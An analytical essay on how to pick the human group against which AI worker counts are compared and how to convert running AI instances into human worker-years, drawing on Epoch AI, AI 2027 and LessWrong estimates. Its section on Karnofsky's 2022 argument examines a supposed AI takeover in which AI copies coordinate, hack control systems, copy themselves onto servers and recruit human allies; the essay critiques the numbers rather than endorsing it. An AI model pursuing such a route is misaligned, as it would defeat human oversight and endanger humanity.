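# Choosing the human comparison class for AI worker counts

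## Starting from the claim: five tests for picking the human group

An AI worker count is an estimate of how many AI instances (running copies of an AI model), or how many human workers' worth of AI labour, a stock of computing hardware can supply. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a 2025 back-of-the-envelope calculation by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates about 7 million workers on the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 model could already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The institute compared the 7 million with three groups of people. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, so the AIs outnumber them by more than three to one. The world's working population is about a hundred times bigger than 7 million, so the AIs are too few to set off explosive economic growth. The frontier laboratories, the companies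 that build the most capable models, employ roughly 10,000 people between them, and the AIs outnumber those people by 700 to one.

The AIs are the same in every ratio, and only the comparison class changes, meaning the group of people whose number is compared with the AI count. The working population is relevant to whether AI labour could make the whole economy grow faster, and the laboratories' staff to whether AI could speed up its own development. Comparing the count with the largest employer's workforce makes 7 million feel large but doesn't help much with questions like these.

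So the claim has to come before the population figure. One workable method is to write the claim as a sentence with a verb and ask who does that thing now. If AI "could replace most labour", the answer is everyone who works. If AI "could speed up AI research", the answer is AI researchers. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about how many human-level AIs a developer could run at the start, credits current progress to thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers and predicts a substantial speed-up once AI workers match or exceed that number. If AI "could overpower a state", the answer is whoever would have to stop it, who may or may not be soldiers.

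A quick way to check the choice of group is to ask whether the claim would be weaker if the group were ten times larger. A million AI researchers would add much less if there were ten times as many human researchers, so human researchers pass this test. The staff of the world's largest employer fail it when the claim is about economic growth, because having ten times as many of them would not change the prospects for growth.

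### The five tests

A group can suit the claim and still be a poor match for the AIs in the count. The simplest of the five tests is scope, meaning whose AIs are counted and whose people they are compared with. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises an October 2026 report on how many agents could run at once on the AI chips that manufacturers ship through 2027: 33 to 171 million with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones. That count passes the test when compared with the world's workforce but fails when compared with the American workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The American ratio is near one and looks dramatic, but the chips sit in many countries and serve customers in more. *Counting AGIs* handles scope carefully, counting only what one developer could run on the hardware that trained its model, then multiplying by the number of rival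 projects: two if the United States and China each have one, three if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all succeed.

A comparison passes the tasks test if the AI instances can do the work that the human group does. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million is based partly on software tasks that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had timed human programmers doing. A comparison with software engineers passes, at least for the parts of the job that resemble those tasks. A comparison with nurses or bricklayers fails, and would still fail if OpenAI bought more chips. Most groups fall somewhere in between, since few jobs are done entirely at a screen.

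AIs and the humans they are compared with may do the same tasks but differ in skill. *Counting AGIs* compares adding a hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to doubling the US workforce, though by its own figure of 135 million US workers, they would add about three quarters. The comparison passes this test because both groups are made up of typical workers. Comparing the same AIs with the world's leading AI researchers would fail, because no number of typical workers could replace those researchers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and comparing a population of geniuses with an ordinary workforce would understate its abilities.

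The allocation share is the fraction of an AI population that is free for the purpose under discussion, and it is usually well below one. To get the 7 million, Epoch AI counted only the roughly 44% of OpenAI's computing power that runs models for users, and left out the rest, which trains models and runs experiments. Users already take up that 44%, so OpenAI would have to switch off ChatGPT to put all 7 million to work on AI research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing resources to run about a million copies for research, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Comparing those copies with the company's own researchers passes the allocation test, because the forecast already sets the rest of the hardware aside for other work. If we apply the same 6% to OpenAI's 2025 hardware,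 in place of the 44%, the 7 million shrink to just under a million. The ratio to the laboratories' staff then drops from 700 to about 95, which is still very large but a much fairer comparison.

A count that starts from all the world's chips needs an earlier cut, because the frontier laboratories do not use most of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at around 20 to 30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, which Epoch AI worked out from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity the company disclosed. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Chip makers had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time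 to install. About 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. Uncertainty about this lag accounts for much of the width of the 20 to 30% range. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory might add another 15%, so the five richest developers would still have less than half.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) tracks chip use separately from ownership because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they run on, while DeepMind cannot use many of the chips Google owns because Google rents them to other firms or needs them for other products. Looking up who owns the chips can therefore give the wrong answer. The estimates of use are rough, especially for DeepMind and Meta.

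Suppose the world's chips could run 100 million instances, and someone wants to know what this means for AI research at the three laboratories. At their late-2025 shares of computing power, the laboratories could run 20 to 30 million of those instances. If each gave research the 6% from the *Compute Forecast*, they would have between 1.2 and 1.8 million research instances in total, split among three competitors. Comparing the full 100 million with the world's AI researchers therefore overstates the case by a factor of 55 or more. That factor will change over time, however. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power each year through 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI estimates, in a deliberately naive illustration, that two laboratories that start with a fifth of the total and keep up that pace would use about 80% of it within five years.

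The remaining test is whether both counts use the same unit, which could be heads, hours or staffed posts. The agents in the October 2026 report are concurrent instances, so they all run at the same moment and could run all year. A payroll lists people who each work perhaps 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so comparing the two counts directly fails the test. The 7 million figure passes because Epoch AI divided the tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person gets through in an eight-hour working day. The result is already in human working days, and multiplying it again because AI can run around the clock would count the extra hours twice. For a control room that someone must watch at all hours, the right figure is the number of chairs, because each chair needs several employees but only one instance. Some AI systems may not come in countable units at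 all. *Counting AGIs* points out that one agent working at ten times human speed is more like ten workers than one, and that a single central system might do the work of a whole company. It therefore counts human professional equivalents instead of agents.

### Karnofsky's three comparisons

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, is a good first case for the tests because it compares one AI population with three human groups in a single sentence. Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could win. The usual argument that they could relies on superintelligence. Karnofsky wants to show that AIs no smarter than people would be enough, so his argument depends on how many of them there are.

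He bases his number on figures adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. He assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He writes that this is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he takes to be about 5 billion.

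Each of the three ratios supports a different part of the argument. The developer would presumably be a company, so the company ratio indicates roughly how much its workforce would grow once training finished. It also sets up the next steps, in which the AIs earn money, buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it. The military ratio introduces the idea of a contest with a very strong opponent. The working-age ratio is most closely related to the conclusion that humanity has a civilisation-level problem if a hostile population is "in the same ballpark as (or larger than) that of all humans".

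| Test | Staff of Intel or Google (over 1,000 times) | US armed forces (over 100 times) | World's working-age population (5–10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Passes: one company's AIs, one company's people | Doubtful: one company's AIs, one state's forces, in an argument about the whole world | Fails at the start, when the AIs are one developer's; passes if AIs everywhere join in |
| Tasks | Passes for desk work, fails for factory work | Fails for most of what soldiers do | Passes for remote work only |
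| Skill | Roughly even | No common measure | Count undersells the AIs |
| Allocation | Passes if the developer gives over all its training hardware | Passes on the premise that the AIs act together | Passes on the same premise |
| Unit | Years of running time against heads | Years of running time against heads | Years of running time against heads |

The company comparison comes out best, although some company jobs fall outside what the AI is assumed to do. Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. That covers a programmer at Google but not a technician in one of Intel's chip plants. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique that appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about research in general. Turning a design into a product requires successive prototypes, components that may be hard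 to get, trials with customers and a regulator's approval, and much of that involves people and takes time.

The copies' tasks have almost nothing in common with those of the armed forces. In Karnofsky's account, the copies recruit human allies, develop weapons, operate robots and military equipment from a distance, and break into the computers that control everyone else's equipment. He does not really suggest that they would fight as soldiers do. Whether any of this works depends on how good the copies are at it and who is guarding the equipment, and hardly at all on the number of people in uniform. "Over 100 times" conveys how big 300 million is, but it is very weak evidence that AIs could defeat an army.

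The assumption about skill affects each comparison differently. Karnofsky supposes that each copy might have the abilities of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, software engineer or quantitative trader. Google already employs such people, so the assumption roughly cancels out in the company comparison. But few of the world's 5 billion people of working age are like that, and 300 million top earners would carry far more economic weight than their 6% share of that population suggests. The term "human-level" hides this difference. The critique cites an objection from Ben Garfinkel's unpublished notes that abilities vary from person to person in any group of humans, so the term doesn't specify which human is meant.

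The premise that the AIs are hostile matters for allocation. For a claim about research, a careful estimate leaves out the AIs that are busy answering customers' questions. Karnofsky's AIs coordinate with one another, including the ones that people are trying to use for help, so on his premise a busy instance may still be available. The discount that cuts a research workforce by a factor of fifty therefore has no obvious place in his argument. A reader who doubts that the AIs would coordinate can dispute that premise without disputing the share of AIs counted.

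The unit affects all three ratios. The 10^30 operations are a quantity of work, so the number of copies they can run depends on the period they are spread over. Spread over a year, they keep 300 million copies going. But the hardware performed them during training, and *Counting AGIs* takes 100 days as the usual length of a training run. Hardware that gets through 10^30 operations in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion of Karnofsky's copies at once, which is nearly a quarter of the working-age population, compared with his 5–10%. Each copy would also run through nights and weekends. However, he assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in the central estimate of Cotra's report. With her central figure and the same training run, the 300 million become 30 million. (Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions taken all together would raise his total, since they also make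 training larger.) At 30 million copies, "over 1,000 times" falls to over 100 times, so the copies still far outnumber the staff of Intel or Google. The comparison with humanity is more fragile, because 30 million is 0.6% of the working-age population, which is too small to be in the same ballpark.

### If the number of copies hardly matters

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* finds a takeover plausible but argues that such large numbers of AI copies are not particularly critical to Karnofsky's conclusion. It expresses doubt that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or that these workers would be broadly useful outside the sectors that suit them. It predicts that rivalry between the United States and China will determine how the hardware is used, perhaps for drones and mining before science. It also finds no clear difference between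 having hundreds of millions of AIs and having a billion until somebody solves the problems of management, supply chains and coordination.

Karnofsky's own text gives this some support. He sets out the superintelligence argument first and tells readers who accept it that they can skip the part about numbers. In an appendix he also considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AIs, and he does not find it reassuring, because a single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money. His story continues until the allies are running "a huge number of AIs". So the critique seems right that the starting number is not critical, but a large number still matters later. The AIs in the story reach that large number over time, limited by how much hardware they could eventually buy, rent or steal, which has little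 to do with how much one developer used for one training run.

The comparisons weaken with a much smaller fleet, such as the one to ten million AIs that the critique itself uses at one point. Karnofsky's company ratio is still more than 30 at ten million AIs and more than three at one million. The military ratio falls to somewhere above three at ten million and may drop below one at one million. The share of the working-age population falls to 0.2% or less, too small to be worth citing. The comparisons then support only the modest claim that a single organisation could acquire, within months, a workforce several times or several dozen times the size of a large technology company's. That is alarming enough for some purposes, but it does not show that the workforce would defeat anybody. The comparison with all of humanity came nearest to showing that, and it is the first to lose its force as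 the fleet shrinks. Even the original 5–10% has to grow ten- to twentyfold before the two populations are equal. Karnofsky says openly that this figure is only a starting point, so his argument depends mainly on his account of growth.

Karnofsky's appendix contains a better group for his purpose. In a passage about AIs looking for ways to seize control of human weapons, he says they might succeed if they "greatly outnumber the humans working on cybersecurity". That comparison starts from what the AIs would be doing, which is breaking into systems, and counts the people who keep intruders out. Both sides work at a computer, so it passes the tasks test, and the scope can be the whole world for both. The question of skill stays open, because an attack may depend on the best few people on either side rather than the average. Even so, a reader would learn more about the danger he has in mind from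 a ratio to the world's cyber defenders than from a ratio to the US Army.

### Uneven skills

A serious objection to the whole exercise is that AI systems are good and bad at different things from people. *Counting AGIs* gives the example of chatbots that earned high marks in university-level tests but could not count the letters in "strawberry". That failure is old, but the unevenness behind it may remain. If an instance is worth five people at one task and none at another, there may be no sensible answer to how many people it is worth overall, and choosing a better human group to divide by will not provide one.

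Epoch AI converted GPT-5's output into workers in two ways. The first counts a token from the model as equal to a token of human thought, at about 380 words a minute, and gives about 80 million workers on OpenAI's hardware. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks, and gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty for the same hardware. Translation would give another figure, because the model needs far fewer tokens to translate than a person's thinking would take. The headline figure of 7 million is a compromise between the methods, so it doesn't describe any particular task.

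*Counting AGIs* tries to fix this with a term for "capabilities per token". A model that scores 0.001 on a task needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person would to do it equally well, so a count of 7 million workers falls to 7,000. (The essay's formula divides by this term, which would make the count rise as the model got worse, but its table of token multipliers implies multiplying by it.) The essay then averages across tasks and treats an average of about one as human-level AI. This average hides the differences between tasks that the objection is about, and the essay concedes that future work should analyze each domain separately.

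The reply is to count task by task. Epoch AI counts only tasks that the models can already perform, and says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. It suggests that as AI takes on more tasks, the number becomes meaningful "at least as a lower bound" on AI's economic impact, because AIs will also do things that no person can. That seems right but incomplete, because for the named task the count is an upper bound. It is the most work that the hardware and the models' efficiency allow, and the AIs will do less if customers don't want that much. For everything the AIs might do, the count is closer to a lower bound, since it leaves out every task that nobody named. A claim that AI could take over software debugging therefore requires a high count for debugging, but low counts on a few tasks are not enough to show that AI's effects will be small.

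The restriction has to apply to the people as well. If the AI count covers only debugging, the human figure should be the time people spend debugging, and the number of people with "engineer" in their job title is far too large. Eight programmers who each debug for one hour of an eight-hour day amount to one full-time debugger, so the AI count should be compared with one worker.

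## Converting round-the-clock running into human working years

Working hours also matter for AI, because an instance can keep running while the programmers sleep. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. An instance that never stops works all 8,760, as many as 4.38 full-time employees, and this ratio is the hours factor.

Some estimates use 3 or 4.2 instead, because they start from a day or a week. For a working day, the ratio is 24 hours to 8, or 3. For a week, it is 168 to 40, or 4.2, because people also have weekends off. Fifty-two 40-hour weeks would make 2,080 hours a year, and two weeks of holiday reduce the total to 2,000 and raise the ratio to 4.38. Each ratio is correct for its own period, so 3 gives the number of people a fleet could stand in for on a working day, but using it for a whole year understates the fleet's labour by almost a third.

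The 2,000 hours are only a convention. The average worker in Germany works roughly 1,350 hours a year, which gives a factor of about 6.5. The average in Mexico is roughly 2,200 hours, which gives a factor of about 4. An instance that runs all year therefore matches about 60% more Germans than Mexicans. Much of the difference comes from part-time jobs, which are common in Germany and lower the average. If the human figure is a headcount of everyone with a job, the average should include part-timers, and using 2,000 hours for Germany would understate the AI count by a third. If the human figure is in full-time equivalents, it already combines part-time jobs into full-time ones, so the hours should be those of a full-time employee.

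Employers who keep a post filled day and night do the same calculation and call the result a relief factor. In a control room, an employee contracted for 2,080 hours a year might be on leave, off sick or in training for 330 of them, which leaves 1,750. A year has 8,760 hours, about five times 1,750, so each post needs five employees, and an AI that can do the whole job replaces all five. But an AI that takes over the front desk of an office that opens from nine to five replaces one receptionist, even if it runs all night.

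### The formula

Hours are only one of the differences between a running instance and a worker. The full conversion is:

worker-years = instances × useful share × serial speed × (8,760 / human annual hours) × relative quality

The number of instances is the average running at once over the year. The useful share is the fraction of the year's hours in which an instance is doing work that someone wants, and serial speed is its speed at that work as a multiple of a person's. Relative quality is the value of the finished work compared with the same amount of a person's work. A thousand instances that are useful half the time, run at twice human speed and produce work worth 80% of a person's would supply 1,000 × 0.5 × 2 × 4.38 × 0.8, or about 3,500, worker-years in a year.

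It is easy to count round-the-clock running twice. The hundred million AIs in *Counting AGIs* are each defined as being as productive as a typical American worker, so they already equal a hundred million workers and need no conversion. A hundred million concurrent instances that matched human speed and quality and always had useful work would instead supply 438 million worker-years, more than three times the American full-time workforce.

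Epoch AI's estimate of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents needs converting into human working years, and the institute used only the hours factor to do it. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code. The method, described in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI uses projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate the number of GPUs, the processors that run AI models, in units of Nvidia's GB300. It then multiplies this by the number of agents each GPU can run at once. Epoch AI lists the other inputs as the cost of an agent-hour and serving benchmarks, which test how much work a chip handles when running a model for users.

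Li and Bye write that these agents, running nonstop, would work as many hours per week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. They evidently used the weekly factor of 4.2, which gives 139 to 718 million before rounding. The yearly factor gives 145 to 749 million, a small difference compared with the fivefold range in the number of agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, and they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

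Li and Bye say they compare only hours, which sets the formula's useful share, serial speed and relative quality to one. They add that data centres may take time to build, so some of the chips could go unused for a while after they ship.

### How much of the time an instance is useful

Running day and night can give an AI instance no advantage over a full-time employee if too few of its hours are useful. A full-time employee works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 23%. At human speed and quality, an instance that is useful for the same share of the year is worth one employee. Below that share, a fleet is worth fewer full-time workers than it has instances.

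| Useful share | Full-time workers per instance | Epoch AI's 33–171 million agents as full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.38 | 145–749 million |
| 75% | 3.3 | 108–562 million |
| 50% | 2.2 | 72–375 million |
| 23% | 1.0 | 33–171 million |
| 10% | 0.4 | 14–75 million |

The true share will depend partly on whether there is demand for that much work. Li and Bye assume that 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, and calculate that this would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year at current API prices (what developers pay to use a model from their own software). If the leading companies' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At those prices, a trillion dollars would pay for about 4 to 8% of the computing power. If the rest sat idle, each instance would count as between a sixth and a third of a full-time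 worker.

That is probably too gloomy, because AI companies also use chips to train models and run experiments, and current prices are unlikely to last. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so a trillion dollars may buy many more hours by then. There could also be a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes one in which access to frontier models becomes more expensive and everyday users move to smaller models. Chips would then rarely be idle for lack of customers, and the useful share would depend more on what the agents did while running.

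Even when there are plenty of customers, they don't arrive evenly through the day. A service that has to answer everyone promptly needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of those chips are mostly idle at night. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, assumes 50% utilisation for this reason, which reduces the hours factor to 2.2. Customers in other time zones and jobs that can wait until night use part of the idle capacity. So a coding agent that works through a queue of tasks could have much higher utilisation than a customer-service agent in one country.

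An instance also loses time waiting for people. Chatbots and coding assistants that respond to one instruction at a time spend most of their time waiting for the user's next command, according to 01.me. If an agent works for five minutes and then waits fifteen for somebody to read the result and approve the next step, its useful share is 25%, and running it round the clock gains almost nothing. At night the approval may not come for eight hours. An agent that can work alone for days would avoid most of this waiting, so greater autonomy could raise the number of workers a fleet is worth even with the same number of chips.

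A chip can serve other sessions while an agent waits, but the wait can still waste hardware. Keeping the waiting agent's context (everything it has read and written so far) in the chip's memory takes up room that another agent could have used, and discarding it means computing it again when the agent resumes. WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026) describes chips that are fully busy but unproductive because they repeatedly recompute the same tokens. It is a press release from a company that sells memory and data systems for AI and so has an interest in the problem looking large, and it gives no figure for how often this happens. Still, the mechanism is a good reason not to treat a chip's utilisation rate as the share of its time spent on useful work.

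Tools and experiments cause delays that no customer or manager can shorten. A programming agent has to wait while a test suite runs, and an AI researcher has to wait for a model to train. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* accounts for this when it divides up a leading company's hardware. It keeps the share that runs AI researchers at about 6% throughout 2027, because a larger share would leave too little computing power for their experiments. Experiments get 35% by the end of that year, nearly six times as much as the researchers who design them.

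Failed runs lower the useful share further. An agent that succeeds in two attempts out of three, and takes as long to fail as to succeed, loses a third of its working time. If there is demand for 80% of an agent's hours, the agent spends 60% of those working rather than waiting, and two thirds of its work succeeds, the useful share is 32% (0.8 × 0.6 × 2/3). Each instance is then worth 1.4 full-time workers. These assumptions are not especially pessimistic, but together they remove almost nine tenths of the extra labour implied by the hours factor.

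The same discounts should apply to people, since employees also wait for approvals, sit through meetings and throw away drafts. If only 70% of a person's 2,000 paid hours are useful, that leaves 1,400 hours, and an instance needs a useful share of 16% to match them. The adjustment depends on how the estimate measured human work. METR's timings come from people doing a particular task, so they leave out most of the interruptions of an ordinary job. In an estimate based on such timings, one hour of AI work replaces more than one paid hour of an employee's time.

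The number of instances may need its own discount, before any discount for useful share. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index of chip performance to estimate how much agent work the world's AI chips can handle. The index models how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent already has 262,000 tokens of context in memory. According to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), when Epoch AI checked the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. That could mean half as many agents or the same number at half the speed, and the worker count halves either way. A count based on measured serving benchmarks should be less affected by this problem than one based on chip specifications.

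### Speed and quality

Serial speed can raise a worker count far more than the hours factor does, but it uses hardware that could have run more instances. The *Compute Forecast* compares two ways of using a thousand of the chips it expects a leading company to have in 2027. They could run 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens a second each, or only 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Making each copy 30 times faster in this way reduces total output by more than 90%, from almost 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

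A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory every time it produces a token. One reading can serve hundreds of copies sharing the chip, but when only a few share it, the chip spends nearly all its time reading parameters to produce a handful of tokens. A worker count must therefore use the number of copies and the speed from the same arrangement. Combining the 440,000 copies of the slower arrangement with the faster one's 1,350 tokens a second would imply 594 million tokens a second, 30 times what the chips could produce even in the slower arrangement, which has the higher total output.

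The worker count also depends on how fast humans are assumed to think. The *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that humans think at 600 words a minute. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of OpenAI's digital workers assumes 380 words a minute. Using Epoch AI's figure, the same AI would run at 79 times human speed, and the worker count would rise by more than half.

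One reader of AI 2027 estimated how many jobs its agents could displace. For September 2026, the reader assumed 50,000 reliable agents thinking at 15 times human speed and working five times as many hours as people. Multiplying the three gives 3.75 million, or roughly 4 million jobs. For October 2027, the reader used 330,000 AI researchers at 57 times human speed, ignored their superhuman ability, assumed they could do any job, and got about 90 million. The factor of five implies a human working year of 1,752 hours, which is a little short for a full-time job but reasonable as an average. A factor of 4.38 would reduce the first estimate to 3.3 million.

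The calculation's weakness is leaving the useful share at 100% for agents that think very fast, since the faster an agent thinks, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting. Suppose a task takes a person seven hours of thinking and one hour of waiting for software to run. An agent at 15 times human speed does the thinking in 28 minutes but still waits the full hour, so it finishes in 88 minutes, about 5.5 times faster than the person. If every job were like this, the 50,000 agents would be worth about 1.2 million workers. At 57 times human speed, the task would take 67 minutes, only 21 minutes less, and the 330,000 agents would be worth about 10 million workers rather than 90 million.

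If each agent can work on another task during the hour of waiting, it recovers most of the lost output. This requires enough separate tasks and enough memory to hold the unfinished ones. Switching tasks suits a company with thousands of small programming jobs better than a research project in which each step depends on the result of the last.

Agents are not always faster than people. When they operate desktop software through its menus and buttons, they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person doing the same task, according to research that 01.me cites, and later steps can take three times as long as earlier ones. The site therefore rates agents as no faster than people at desktop work, but 10 to 100 times as productive at writing code and documents. It doesn't show how it arrived at the second range, whose ends differ by a factor of ten. A single serial speed for all office work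 would hide the difference between these two kinds of work.

Relative quality is the hardest term to quantify. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. That result is hard to convert into a fraction, because work slightly below the standard may be worth nothing if the employer has to start again, or most of its full value if a colleague can fix it quickly. One practical approach is to subtract the correction time. If an employee needs four hours to correct something that would have taken eight hours to do from scratch, the AI's work is worth half as much as a person's. The same failures should not also be deducted from the useful share, because that would count them twice.

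### Counting the hours twice

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers is measured in eight-hour working days, so it already includes the factor of 3 for running 24 hours a day. The only adjustment left is for weekends and holidays. OpenAI's models run 365 days a year and a full-time employee works about 250, so the remaining factor is 365 / 250, or 1.46 (4.38 / 3). This raises the estimate to about 10 million. Multiplying by the full 4.38 would count the factor of 3 twice and give 31 million.

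The figure also already accounts for speed. Epoch AI says it glossed over how fast the systems run, but this doesn't change the total, because a day's token output depends on how many instances ran, how long they ran and how fast. A million instances produce as many tokens in a day as a hundred thousand that run ten times faster. Speed would still matter for estimating how soon a single project could finish.

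Epoch AI's estimate of daily tokens also already accounts for part of the useful share. One of its two methods starts from the roughly 4 billion messages that ChatGPT sends each day. People asked for those answers, so the total already excludes idle chips and should not be discounted again for idleness. A discount for wrong or useless answers would still be fair. The other method starts from OpenAI's hardware and assumes that the chips achieve 5 to 30% of their theoretical computing speed. That percentage is not a useful share, because it describes how efficiently a chip runs a model and doesn't measure whether anybody needed the result.

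This conversion should count only newly generated tokens, because agents reread their earlier work at every step. More than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, come from stored prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. In a set of METR experiments quoted by Milkweed in *Compute as People*, an agent took in about 29 million tokens during an average eight-hour run and generated about 499,000. Epoch AI equates a person's eight-hour day with 240,000 tokens. By that measure, the agent did the work of about two people if only generated tokens count, and of more than 120 if all tokens count.

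### Forgetting that people go home

Milkweed's own estimate errs in the opposite direction. The post uses METR's results to calculate that about $80 of AI use at API prices did what took people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Renting an H100 chip for an hour cost about twice that, so half an hour on the chip did an hour of expert work, at least on tasks that the models could already do. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If all of them ran models, they would do 8 million hours of human work every hour. Milkweed compares this with roughly a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add only about 1% to the world's knowledge workforce.

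But only about 228 million of the billion knowledge workers are working at an average moment, assuming a 2,000-hour year. The 8 million should therefore be compared with 228 million rather than a billion, which gives 3.5%. Converting the AI side instead gives the same answer, because 8 million work-hours in every hour of the year equal the labour of about 35 million full-time workers, or 3.5% of a billion. The post could have avoided this error by using the 2,000-hour year in one of its own footnotes, which quotes METR dividing an engineer's annual salary by 2,000 hours to get an hourly wage.

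The mistake has a limited effect on Milkweed's forecast. The post assumes that the cost of running models will keep falling at least tenfold a year, so that the chips could do 1% of knowledge work in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of it in 2027. At that rate, correcting the hours moves these dates forward by about eight months. A low useful share would move them back, and at 23% the two adjustments would cancel, leaving the original 1% about right. But readers couldn't tell from the post that the figure depended on this coincidence.

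01.me seems to make the same slip, although it defines its digital employees as working 40 hours a week. It starts with the 3,000 tokens a second that an eight-GPU server can produce, halves that to allow for peaks in demand, and divides by the 100 tokens a second each digital employee needs. This gives 15 digital employees per server and about 6.8 million worldwide, or 0.7% of a billion knowledge workers. But those are 15 sessions running all week. A digital employee who needs a session for only 40 hours leaves it free for the other 128, so the same servers could support 4.2 times as many, or more than 28 million. The lower figure would be right if all the digital employees worked the same 40 hours, but the site has already halved the servers' output to allow for busy periods.

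The correction also changes what limits the number of digital employees, from the number of GPUs to customer spending. As a cross-check, 01.me divides the AI industry's revenue by the monthly price of one digital employee and gets about 8 million. This calculation already uses a 160-hour working month, so it needs no adjustment for hours. 01.me treats this figure as broadly consistent with its GPU-based estimate of 6.8 million, and concludes that the number of GPUs is the tightest constraint. Once both figures refer to employees with a 40-hour week, the GPUs could support more than three times as many as customers were paying for.

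## The total workforce

The largest group to compare an AI count with is everyone who works. This comparison suits claims that AI could replace most labour or make the economy grow very fast. Epoch AI, in its 2025 estimate of OpenAI's digital workers, gives the usual argument for fast growth, which is that labour limits growth, and the human population cannot double every year but the number of AI chips can. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce and the economy could both grow many times faster than they do now.

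The workforce is a poorer guide to whether an economy could keep running without people. Teachers, nurses, cooks and hairdressers have jobs because people need them. An economy of machines would not need their work, though it would still need mining, electrical work and the construction of chip plants. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes a phase in which AI directs human labourers, followed by one in which fully autonomous robot factories replace them. Only the second phase would make people unnecessary, and it requires physical machines that software instances cannot replace, however many there are.

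### Working age, labour force and employment

Most world totals come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. *Work and Employment* (Rohenkohl, Arriagada and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) explains the ILO's categories. The working-age population is everyone aged 15 or over. The labour force is the part of that population that either has a job for pay or profit (the employed) or has none but is looking for one and could start (the unemployed). Students, pensioners and people who look after relatives without pay are of working age but outside the labour force.

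*Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports the ILO's projection that 4.9% of the labour force, or 186 million people, will be unemployed in 2026. That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have jobs. According to FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for World* (2025), a series from the US Federal Reserve's data service, 58.1% of people aged 15 and over had jobs in 2024. The working-age population is therefore about 6.2 billion.

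We can check the 3.6 billion total against figures for informal workers, who have no contract, protection or reliable income. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* reports that informal work made up 57.9% of world employment in 2025. The ILO counts about 2.1 billion informal workers, and dividing that count by the 57.9% share also gives about 3.6 billion workers in all.

The table compares these groups with AI labour equal to 100 million full-time workers. The American column is based on the assumption that all of this labour serves American customers. The American figures are rounded and mostly for 2024. They cover people aged 16 and over, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons.

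| Group | World | 100 million AI workers as a share | United States | 100 million AI workers as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 8.3 billion | 1.2% | 342 million | 29% |
| Working age | 6.2 billion | 1.6% | 269 million | 37% |
| Labour force | 3.8 billion | 2.6% | 168 million | 60% |
| Employed | 3.6 billion | 2.8% | 161 million | 62% |
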